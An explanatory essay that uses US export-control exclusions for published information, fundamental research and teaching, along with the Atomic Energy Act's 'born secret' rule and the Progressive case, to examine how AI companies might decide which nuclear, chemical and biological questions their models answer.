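# Export control exemptions as a guide to which nuclear, chemical and biological questions AI models should answer

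## How export controls treat information and how AI models decline questions

Export control laws require a government licence before listed goods, software or information go to a foreign country or a foreign person. Much of export control concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, can serve a paint factory or a chemical weapons plant. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for dual-use items, and the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military ones. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission run separate controls on nuclear technology and equipment.

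Companies that offer AI models to the public also have to decide which nuclear, chemical and biological questions the models will answer, and for whom. A model trained on the scientific literature can explain reactor physics, summarise a virology paper or work out why an experiment went wrong. Export officials have had to decide which information to control since at least the 1970s, and much of their work consists of exemptions, which are classes of information that anyone may pass on without a licence. These exemptions may not carry over to AI models, because export law mostly deals with a known document going to a known recipient, while a model composes a new answer for someone the company often cannot identify.

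### Why the law covers information as well as goods

Many controlled items are far less useful without the software, technical data or assistance that goes with them, as Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta note in *Controls on intangible transfers of technology and additive manufacturing*, a survey of developments in 2017. All four multilateral export control regimes therefore require controls on "intangible transfers" such as emails, uploads and training. These regimes are the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods).

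In 1976, a Pentagon advisory panel of industry executives and officials made an influential argument that export controls should prioritize information over products. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. It concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", mattered far more to a rival country than finished products did. The panel found that the fundamental science of jet engines was already largely public, and that the critical knowledge lay in design and development. It also stressed that nobody can take know-how back after releasing it.

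The panel's second finding was that the more active the relationship between supplier and recipient, the more know-how is transferred. A firm that builds a complete factory abroad and teaches the staff to run it transfers almost all of its current practice, while one that sells a finished product usually transfers little. These were judgements by insiders thinking about Soviet-bloc industry, not measurements, and they may not hold in the same way for biology. The point about teaching is still awkward for AI companies, because a chatbot that takes follow-up questions is more like an instructor than a library.

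### List, item, destination, licence

Export controls start from a list of items. According to the University of Montana's glossary, the US Commerce Control List sorts each of its categories into five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), gives the EAR definition of "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item, in any form, from blueprints to conversation. The corresponding ITAR term is "technical data".

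To be controlled, information has to be connected to a listed item. The EAR control technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use items on the list, according to the rule reproduced on the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page. The word "required" narrows the control considerably. In a 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann explains that under the international version of the test, the information must be required to reach the performance levels, characteristics or functions that the control covers. He writes that basic machine-learning algorithms mostly fail this test, even when they are used in a controlled system, because they have so many other applications.

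Suppose a US firm wants to email unpublished production drawings for a listed pump to a buyer abroad. *Steps for Using the EAR*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists what the firm must know: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The firm first checks whether the drawings fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which they do because they are unpublished. It then finds the matching list entry, which gives a reason for control, and looks up the buyer's country on the Country Chart, a grid of destinations and reasons for control. An X in the relevant cell means the firm needs a licence unless an exception applies.

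Even if the cell is blank, the firm must still check who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the item. This duty also applies to items that are not on the list. Such rules, which lawyers call catch-all controls, cover, among other things, transfers destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Technology can be released through conversation or by letting a visitor inspect equipment in a way that reveals how it works. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, universities, research institutions and biochemical firms are typical users of deemed export licences, and the rule does not apply to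 foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

Other jurisdictions put less weight on nationality. British government guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, bases control on whether a transfer goes to a person or destination overseas. The EU's dual-use regulation had no equivalent of the deemed export when Bromley and colleagues surveyed it, so European governments had to rely on other policies, such as visa screening, for foreign students in sensitive courses.

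### Exclusions and licence exceptions

Exporters can send information without applying for a licence by two routes, which people outside the field often confuse. One is an exclusion, which puts information outside the system altogether. US law excludes published information, the results of fundamental research and material taught in ordinary courses, among other things. According to BIS, someone whose item and activity are both outside the EAR has no obligations under those regulations. The sender does not have to fill in a form or ask who the reader is.

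A licence exception leaves the information inside the system. BIS describes it as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. An exporter who uses one certifies that the conditions hold and must keep records. Against some prohibitions, such as an order denying a particular person export privileges, no exception is available at all. (Being inside the system does not in itself mean needing a licence, either. Plenty of items are subject to the EAR and travel freely to most places.)

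The same distinction applies to AI models. A company that lets its model discuss any published paper with anyone is applying something like an exclusion. Letting the model discuss certain papers only with verified laboratory staff is closer to a licence exception, because the content stays sensitive and permission depends on facts about the user that someone has to check.

Publicly available technology is excluded from export controls, but an American who wants to send it abroad must still comply with a separate ban on supporting weapons proliferation, as BIS notes in its step on public information. The sender is still responsible for what they help others do with the technology.

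### Classified, controlled, or neither

Export-controlled information is different from secret information, which an authorised official has classified. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, *Classified National Security Information*, an official can classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it; its subject falls into one of eight areas, which include weapons of mass destruction; and the official can describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Nuclear weapons design is subject to separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act.

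The pump manufacturer's drawings meet none of the conditions for classification. No official has classified them and the government does not own them, yet the firm may need a licence to email them. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, a US government register of sensitive categories, describes export-controlled information as unclassified. The two systems also treat leaks differently. Leaking a secret does not automatically declassify it, whereas the EAR treats information as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on.

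Everything else, which is most of science, lies outside both systems. This includes textbooks, journals and course material, as well as unpublished information that has nothing to do with making or using an item. The ITAR, as reproduced by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". But information outside both systems can still be dangerous. The exclusion for published work depends on whether the work is public, and nobody has to assess what it contains. An AI company that adopted the exclusion wholesale would also be exempting public information without assessing its content.

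### How a deployed model withholds an answer

A refusal is when a model declines to answer all or part of a question because of a safety rule. Developers can train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests to decline or by rewarding it for declining them. Trained refusals can take the whole conversation into account, but they can also be inconsistent. A model can decline one harmless question and answer a nearly identical one.

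Many companies add a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels a question or an answer as allowed or restricted. It can check the user's message before the main model replies, the reply as it is generated, or both. Engineers can retrain the classifier or change its threshold without changing the main model, so it is easier to adjust than refusals trained into the main model. However, its label may come with little explanation.

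Once a question is labelled restricted, the company decides separately how to handle it. It can block the answer, use a fallback that sends the question to a less capable model for a weaker reply, or run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users answers that it withholds from the public. Trusted access is the closest of these to a licence, and it faces an old objection. The Defense Science Board panel advised against relying on a recipient's promises about end use where know-how was concerned. Vetting a person is a stronger check than accepting a promise, but a vetted user still keeps what they have learned after the access ends.

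These systems restrict some harmless questions (false positives) and let through some dangerous ones (false negatives). Dangerous questions are presumably rare, so even with a low false positive rate, a system can restrict far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. In a hypothetical case where ten of a million biology questions a day are dangerous, a classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly restricts 1 per cent of the rest would restrict about 10,000 harmless questions a day, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous one it catches. Loosening the threshold would let through many of those harmless questions, but probably more of the dangerous ones too.

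Counting errors in this way assumes that someone can identify dangerous questions. Researchers do this using the concept of uplift, which is the help a person gets from a model beyond what other available sources would give. An answer that repeats an encyclopaedia entry gives almost no uplift, however alarming its subject, but one that saves a novice months of reading may give a lot, even if every sentence in it is already in print. Uplift therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. The publication test in export law would be a good stand-in for uplift if finding, understanding and combining published work took no effort, but for most people it takes considerable effort.

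### Four kinds of question

Four kinds of question show where a proposed boundary works and where it fails. The simplest kind is about a textbook principle, such as why a nuclear reactor uses a moderator. The moderator slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split the fuel's atoms. Teachers explain this to teenagers, and it is hard to think of an export rule or a sensible model policy that would restrict it.

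The next kind of question is about the content of one published paper, such as what a named vaccine paper concluded. The model adds little beyond convenience and perhaps plainer language. If the paper is public, the case is easy under export law. Cases are harder when scientists or officials come to regret that a paper is public, or try to stop its publication.

A synthesis of many published sources is a harder case, because it may not exist anywhere until the model writes it, even if every finding in it is already in print. A harmless example is a review of research on why some vaccines need boosters. The White House order on classification allows US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association that the items do not reveal separately and that itself meets the standards for classification. This provision does not cover a chatbot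 summarising journals, because the information must still be under government ownership or control, but it shows that the US government has long accepted that a collection can be more sensitive than its parts.

The last kind is advice fitted to the asker's own work. For example, a student describes a routine classroom experiment in which the yeast did not grow, and asks why. The general facts about yeast are public, but the diagnosis is not, because it did not exist before the student asked. Export law has a similar category. Wassenaar's definition of technology, as Bromley and colleagues report it, includes technical assistance such as instruction, training and consulting. LBNL's *Export Control Overview* lists teaching a foreign national how to design a military item as an example of an export under the ITAR. The 1976 finding about active teaching applies most directly to tailored advice,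 and an exemption for published information helps least with it.

### What a usable boundary must do

An AI company needs a boundary that restricts answers because they would help someone cause injury, not because they contain a frightening word. The company must also be able to apply it in seconds, because chat users will not wait and no official is on hand to decide. An exporter who is unsure whether an item needs a licence, by contrast, can ask BIS for an advisory opinion and wait for the reply.

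These demands conflict. It is usually quick to check whether a paper is public, but public availability is only loosely related to harm. Uplift is much more closely related to harm, but it depends on what the asker already knows and can do, which a model can rarely find out from one message.

The boundary must also be explainable to the person refused. Export law sets a fairly high standard for this, at least on paper, because the control list is public and an exporter who needs a licence can read the entry that requires it. A student whose yeast question triggers a classifier may be told only that the topic is restricted. Without a reason, the student cannot tell whether to rephrase the question, apply for trusted access or complain about a mistake. However, a very exact reason could point an ill-intentioned user towards the part of the answer that matters.

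## The US exclusions for published information, fundamental research and teaching

The US exclusions took much of their present shape from a Cold War argument about whether open American science was helping to arm the Soviet Union. Washington had debated restraints on scientific communication since a 1976 Defense Science Board report, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security* recounts how the Reagan administration tried to impose such restraints in several fields in the early 1980s. Export controls especially troubled researchers, because a conversation with a foreign colleague could require a licence and the rules were vague about which conversations did.

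### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem by a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of US technology, much of it with direct military relevance, but that very little had come through universities or open scientific communication. The panel was particularly concerned about the "know-how" that a visitor gains from long participation in a research project. That fits the 1976 finding that active teaching transfers more than documents do.

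The panel divided university research into a large open area, some work that the government should classify, and a small grey area between them. It advised against any restriction unless a technology met four criteria: it was moving quickly from basic science to application; it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques; its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit; and the United States was the only source, or the only other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. The last two criteria address much the same question that AI researchers ask when they study uplift.

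For work that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel suggested written agreements between the government and the university. An agreement could keep nationals of certain countries out of a project, or give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against using the EAR and ITAR for such work.

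President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set a simpler rule, that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. If national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, agencies were to use classification. They had to decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and to review their grants periodically afterwards.

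The directive is less clear than it looked to scientists, for whom the only question seemed to be whether an agency had classified the work. It covers only federally funded research, and its ban on other restrictions has an exception for those "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that would let the administration reassert control. The Federation of American Scientists' obituary of Corson (2012) cited Harold Relyea's judgement that the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly.

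BIS has since rejected the broadest reading of NSDD-189. When it rewrote its definitions, a commenter argued that the government could restrict federally funded research only by classifying it. In its notice of the new rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS called this incorrect because its authority also covers unclassified technology, including funded research that fails the EAR's test for fundamental research.

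### What counts as published

An exporter who wants to know whether a document falls outside the EAR first has to ask whether it contains any "technology" at all. An explanation of an item's basic function or purpose does not count, as BIS states in the questions and answers that accompanied the 2016 revision. If the document does contain technology, section 734.3(b)(3) offers several ways out, and any one of them is enough. The most important for science are publication, fundamental research and teaching. (Patents, non-proprietary system descriptions and certain telemetry data have exclusions of their own.)

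Under section 734.7, unclassified technology counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". As of August 2026, the section's examples include subscriptions anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. When BIS proposed the wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015), it described it as substantially the same as that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the two other multilateral regimes. Apart from exceptions for some encryption software and gun-making files, the test does not depend on the subject of the information or on what a reader could do with it.

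Information can count as published even if it reaches only a small audience. BIS gives the example of an invitation-only conference for leading researchers, who must apply for a place. It counts as open if any technically qualified person may apply, the organisers choose on scientific merit, and those attending may take notes. It is not open if the organisers ban notes altogether. Information can still count as published even if it is copyrighted or the library that holds it has guards at the door.

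A manuscript can count as published before it is accepted, when an author sends it to co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, intending to make it public if it is accepted. The same applies to a manuscript or dataset sent with that intention to researchers doing fundamental research.

This means that publishing information can take it out of the control system. One commenter on the 2016 rule objected that posting something on the internet was a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up, and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS still confirmed that technology published this way is not subject to the EAR. It also agreed that its definition does not address information posted by someone other than the rightful owner, and left those cases to other laws. An AI company that treats everything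 on the open web as published would be adopting the loosest version of the rule.

### Research that its authors are free to publish

Section 734.8 exempts research results from export controls even before they are published. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics and of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The resulting technology must also be "intended to be published", which in practice means the researchers are free to publish it. BIS presumes that research at an accredited US university qualifies, but the facts can rebut the presumption. Research in a company laboratory can qualify too.

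One of BIS's examples is a project by a British and an American university to identify what carries the Marburg virus. The researchers are free to publish their results and anything others have released to them. The two universities can discuss methods and results without a licence, and foreign staff can work on the project in the United States without this counting as a deemed export. Sending samples of the virus to Britain would still require a licence, because the exclusion covers information and software, not physical objects.

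Researchers lose the exclusion by accepting a restriction on what they may publish. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect patent rights, if the delay is temporary, or to make sure that the paper does not disclose the sponsor's confidential information. If the sponsor can also decide to keep the new results as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies. If a scientist leaves a method out of a paper because of security concerns, the omitted part becomes subject to the EAR but the rest does not. Losing the exclusion affects only future exports, and results qualify again once all the restrictions have expired or the parties have lifted them.

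The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* describes the EAR and ITAR exclusions as available only when research is free of government prepublication review. BIS interprets the EAR less strictly. In its example, the Defense Department funds a project on condition that it has 90 days to review papers and can approve or reject foreign participants. Researchers who follow those conditions do not violate the EAR, but if they export results in breach of them, the results lose the exclusion and the researchers may face criminal penalties.

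The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology that someone brings in to carry it out. Suppose a company wants to share confidential process data with a university group that includes a Chinese scientist. If the company lets the group publish the data freely, the EAR do not apply. If they have agreed to keep the data secret, the company has to work out whether it needs a licence before sharing it, even if the group will publish all its own findings.

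An AI conversation has inputs and outputs too. A user might upload a confidential protocol and ask for help with an experiment whose results will be public. Under the EAR, the public results would not exempt the protocol, so a company borrowing this rule would have to consider the uploaded material separately.

### Teaching, and the narrower rules for military items

The EAR also exclude information that an academic institution releases by teaching a catalogue course or an associated teaching laboratory. In BIS's example, a professor teaches a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very high-speed integrated circuits to a class with many foreign students. The professor needs no licence, even if some students come from countries to which exports of the technology would require one. The professor also needs no licence to discuss unpublished laboratory results in the course or to teach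 it at a foreign university.

A company that runs its own courses on high-performance machine tools most likely does not qualify for the teaching exclusion, because it is not an academic institution. Its material could be excluded only if it ran a seminar open enough to count as publication. The teaching exclusion depends on who is teaching and in what setting, and hardly at all on how advanced the material is. This is hard to reconcile with the Defense Science Board's finding about active teaching. The Corson panel's evidence that universities had leaked little partly justifies the exclusion, but that evidence concerned Soviet acquisitions before 1982.

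The ITAR's exclusion for commonly taught general principles instead depends on what the information is. In 2015 BIS proposed similar wording for the EAR, without intending to change what the EAR covered. Twenty-seven commenters objected that "general" and "commonly" could bring courses with advanced or novel content under control. BIS accepted that the new wording could be read that way and went back to the old text.

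The ITAR's counterpart to published information, "public domain", is also narrower. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in February 2026, lists channels such as bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, libraries and patents. Conferences count if they take place in the United States, and fundamental research counts if it takes place at accredited US institutions of higher learning. Public release in any other form counts once the relevant government agency approves it. A talk at an open conference in Canada would satisfy the EAR's conference test but not the ITAR's. The University of Washington's interpretation, in *Public Domain (ITAR)*, also counts websites without access controls.

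The State Department proposed new definitions of technical data and public domain in *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), but held them back when BIS finished its own revision in 2016. The channels in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) match those in the 2026 text.

### The thesis on the library shelf

BIS has long used a doctoral thesis to explain how publication and fundamental research fit together. The thesis concerns technology that requires a licence for every destination except Canada. Nobody has published it for general distribution, but the university has a copy, and the author wants to send another to a colleague overseas. BIS replies that the answer may depend on where in the university the thesis is. If it is not readily available in the library, it is not published. Even then it may be outside the EAR, if the research behind it qualified as fundamental. For a colleague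 in any country but Canada, the same text can therefore have any of these outcomes:

| Circumstances | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The library keeps the thesis on open shelves and lists it in the catalogue | Published, so outside the EAR |
| The only copy is in a department office, but the research was fundamental | Outside the EAR as a result of fundamental research |
| The only copy is in a department office, and a sponsor may withhold the results | Subject to the EAR; the author needs a licence or an exception |
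| The sponsor later gives up that right, and the author is free to publish | Outside the EAR again |

The status attaches to the information, so one copy on the open shelves releases every other copy. A librarian who moves the thesis out of a locked office and onto those shelves changes its legal position, but any dangerous content stays the same. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which row applies. A classifier that sees only a question and a draft answer cannot tell either, because it would need a record of where the information came from and on what terms.

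The thesis answer used to be part of the regulations. It was one of dozens in a supplement that BIS removed in 2016. The older version of the answer gave open stacks and a catalogue reference as an example of being readily available. BIS argued that such answers were illustrative and belonged on its website. Thirty commenters wanted them kept in the regulations, some because answers on a website would carry less weight and could change without a formal rulemaking. BIS replied that none of them had identified a substantive provision missing from the new text.

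The thesis answer is still current guidance. The EAR still refer readers to the website for examples, and the *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* index on BIS's site lists the 2016 set. According to a notice on the same page, nothing there creates enforceable rights, so exporters can rely on the answer less than when it was printed in the regulations.

The EAR once had a price test, under which information in general distribution counted as published if it was free or its price did not exceed the cost of reproduction and distribution. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, includes the wording. More expensive material could still count as published in another way, such as by being in a library open to the public. Under the price test, BIS told a consulting firm that its manuals on circuit manufacturing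 were subject to the EAR because they cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. The current section 734.7 has no general price limit, and the 2016 answers omit this example. An expensive journal can therefore count as published if anyone may subscribe, although a conference fee must still be reasonably related to the conference's cost.

### Why the exclusions exist

BIS explains in an answer about patents that export controls could not restrict access to the information, because anyone can take it from the public record and pass it on. The Corson panel had similarly said of science in general that what is available inside the United States is, in practice, available abroad. It added that the Soviet Union had many other channels, and that universities had no way to monitor where information and people went.

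This argument is strong for a patent or a well-known paper, and weaker for a technically public report that hardly anyone can find or understand. An AI company can still control its model's answers about published information, though whether refusing achieves anything depends on how much uplift the answer would have given.

The National Academies panel also noted that the Constitution limits the government's power to restrain scientific communication, and that scientists have broad rights to spread information within the country. Because this limit applies to the government, it does not transfer directly to a private company that declines to answer a question. It would matter if officials told the company what to refuse.

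The third argument is that openness makes the country safer, because science that advances quickly protects it better than science kept secret. The panel called this, its preferred policy, "security by accomplishment". Scientists need access to earlier findings, often from unrelated fields, and need others to criticise their work. Controls could slow innovation and make it harder to train researchers. Reagan's directive reflected the same idea in describing the free exchange of ideas as vital to American science. Of the three arguments, this one probably applies best to AI models, because a biologist who cannot get an answer loses time whether a government or a company withholds it.

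None of these reasons is that the excluded information is harmless. The panel judged that for most university research the benefits of openness outweighed the possible military benefits to the Soviet Union. BIS acknowledges the risk more directly when it advises a professor who wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished work on advanced ceramics. It says the professor probably needs no licence, but should assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value. The 2016 version of this answer keeps that warning but omits an earlier offer to put a worried professor in touch with government scientists.

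Information excluded from the EAR can still be subject to other laws. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns researchers that sending publicly available information to an embargoed country may still require a licence.

The panel was also thinking of the Soviet Union, which had capable scientists of its own, so the question was how much faster it could build something with American help. The panel said that problems involving developing countries might one day overshadow the Soviet one, but left them to a later study. Wallerstein, a former US official, recalled that by the 1990s the government recognised that biotechnology could greatly help states such as Iraq and North Korea, as well as terrorists, to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The balance the panel struck in 1982 with a superpower in mind is weak evidence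 about what a model should tell a novice without the support of a laboratory.

### The tests applied to the four kinds of question

A textbook principle passes easily. An explanation of why a reactor needs a moderator is in any number of published books, teachers cover it in ordinary courses, and it probably does not amount to "technology" in the first place. The ITAR's rule on general principles would give the same result. (The separate nuclear controls may still apply to harder questions about reactors.)

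The exclusion also covers the content of a single published paper, however alarming the paper is. A summary in plainer language adds nothing that the public could not already read, at least as the law defines availability. That changes if the authors withheld part of their method for security reasons and the user asks the model to reconstruct it. Under BIS's answer on self-redaction, the withheld part is subject to the EAR even though the published part is not. An AI company could adopt this distinction fairly easily, and it would be more precise than refusing to discuss the paper at all.

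A synthesis of many sources is harder to classify. Section 734.7 has no separate provision for compilations, and a new conclusion does not count as published merely because the findings behind it are. If a scientist writes the synthesis as a review article, it counts as published as soon as it is submitted to a journal. The new conclusions in a synthesis written privately for one foreign client have no such protection, although they would need a licence only if they amounted to controlled technology and no exception applied. Whether a model's answer can count as published is a separate legal question, but under the terms of the exclusion, a reply to one user looks more like the private synthesis than the article.

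Under these tests, advice on the asker's own work may be excluded from control in one setting but not in another. If the student whose yeast will not grow is in a university's teaching laboratory, the instructor's diagnosis falls within the teaching exclusion. If two university groups are working on an open project, they can discuss a failed experiment as part of fundamental research. But according to BIS, a professor who advises a foreign company on manufacturing very small electronic devices may need a licence if the advice releases controlled technology. The professor could pass on the same knowledge in all these settings. The treatment depends on whether the work belongs to a course, an open project or a private business, and a company running a chatbot usually has only the user's word for that.

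## Nuclear information: the Progressive case and a classifier built with the US government

The EAR exclusions depend mostly on whether information is available to the public, or on the terms under which researchers and teachers produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead restricts nuclear weapons information based on its content. It can therefore restrict an idea that a private citizen works out alone from library books, and publishing the idea does not lift the restriction.

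### Restricted from the moment it exists

The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The definition, repeated in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data the government has declassified. If officials had not declassified so much, the definition, read literally, would cover much of what a nuclear engineering student learns.

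Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret". James Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a New York Law Journal column, described this as a unique theory for an injunction against the press. The government had to show that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires, such as reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign country. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

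Restricted Data is classified until an official acts to make it public, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official acts to classify it. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the government must decide from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish without undue risk, and declassify that data.

The current regulations soften this in practice. As of July 2026, new information that fits the definition is presumptively classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides its status. But if private people generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce in the Federal Register that it has made a determination, though it need not reveal details. The two provisions fit together awkwardly, because something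 a physicist works out at home may be presumed classified even though only two officials have the authority to classify it.

The director's decision is closer to an assessment of uplift than anything in the EAR exclusions. The director considers whether knowledgeable observers already know the information, whether it would significantly help a potential adversary or a terrorist, and what its publication would contribute to public discussion and economic growth. The director may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Under its published presumptions, the department starts by treating basic science, most information about civilian power reactors and anything solely about public health and safety as unclassified, and detailed weapon designs as restricted, even for retired weapons.

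### Civil nuclear assistance, where publication does count

The same Act is also the basis for a much more permissive rule, Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, which controls unclassified American help to foreign nuclear programmes, including designs, operating manuals, training and consulting. It covers ordinary power-station technology because reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, according to the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies have general authorisation to help many countries, but must still report what they transfer. They need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy to help other countries, or to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country.

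Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information, publicly available technology or the results of fundamental research. Its test of public availability is much like the EAR's. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), marketing brochures and talks in an open forum qualify, but information that a buyer can get only from the seller, and cannot share without permission, does not. Part 810 defines fundamental research much as Reagan's directive did. As under the EAR, research loses the exemption if a sponsor can withhold results as trade secrets.

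In one of the department's examples, a company wants to give a foreign customer seminars on nuclear technology, using published information from a government database. The seminars are outside Part 810 if they use only that information. But the department adds that an interpretation or analysis of public information may be subject to the rule if the analysis is not itself public. This guidance is clearer than the EAR on synthesis. A consultant who reads fifty public reports and gives a foreign client an unpublished analysis of them may need authorisation, even though the client could have read the same reports.

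### An article assembled from open sources

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was ready to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. The editors wanted to show that government secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens from debating nuclear policy properly.

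According to District Judge Robert Warren's March opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the managing editor sent the manuscript to the Energy Department and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data, asked the magazine not to publish it, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined. The government sued on 8 March, and Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day.

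Morland argued that any diligent person could have found the same material. The government disputed this, saying that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued more broadly that facts from the public domain can become harmful when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. On this view, a court should compare the practical effect of the new article with that of the earlier disclosures, even if each fact had already appeared somewhere.

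Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, after offering the parties mediation. He thought it was the first prior restraint of its kind against a publication in US history. He wrote that the article might let a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. He gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise which information was relevant and to ask the right questions. He decided the risks were too unequal to allow publication, because a mistake in the magazine's favour could contribute to nuclear war, while a mistake in the government's favour could be corrected later.

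Some of Warren's reasoning is weak. He answered the claim that the information was easy to obtain by noting that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one. But by his own account, most countries would have lacked the industry to build one whatever they knew. The ruling is also a less direct test of the assembly argument than later accounts suggest. Warren found, relying on an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature. He therefore did not have to decide whether he would have stopped an article made up entirely of public information.

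The magazine asked Warren to reconsider after learning that officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing the relevant concepts, which had then sat on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. In a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979), Warren held that the error had not put the reports in the public domain, and that nobody could show whether foreign scientists had seen them. Under the EAR, by contrast, a thesis on an open library shelf counts as published. Newspaper and magazine articles that had touched on the same ideas did not help the magazine either, because Warren considered them speculative and incomplete. According to MTSU, the defendants could not read this opinion at the time because it was classified.

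The case ended because the information was published elsewhere. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter that identified published sources. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another paper printed a private citizen's letter that disclosed the secret. The government then gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether facts can become restricted when someone puts them together.

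Under the current regulations, trained officials can classify a document that contains only unclassified facts on two grounds. The first is association, in which two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when someone combines them in a specific way. The second is compilation, in which a large number of similar unclassified items become sensitive through their selection, arrangement or completeness. Officials normally mark which paragraphs of a classified document are secret, but they never do this for a compilation, presumably because no single paragraph is secret on its own. The distinction is also useful for judging a model's answers. Length is a poor guide to how sensitive an answer is, because a short reply that connects two facts might matter more than a long literature review.

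In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may well apply to AI models. They see a high chance of liability if a model's output reveals Restricted Data, even if the model synthesised it from public sources. "High" seems too strong, because the precedent is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts, and the Act requires intent or reason to believe that harm will follow. But Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren largely inferred the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the article, and that AI companies have publicly warned about what their models might reveal. They also think the legal position may depend on whether a company can filter what its model produces. A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download loses most of that control, and the weights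 themselves might count as restricted.

### Why officials do not confirm what is already public

Like other classified information, Restricted Data stays classified after a leak, though a senior official considers declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. In the meantime, people with access to classified nuclear information must not confirm or add to what has appeared in public. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would help someone without a security clearance find the information, or would confirm that it is classified or technically accurate.

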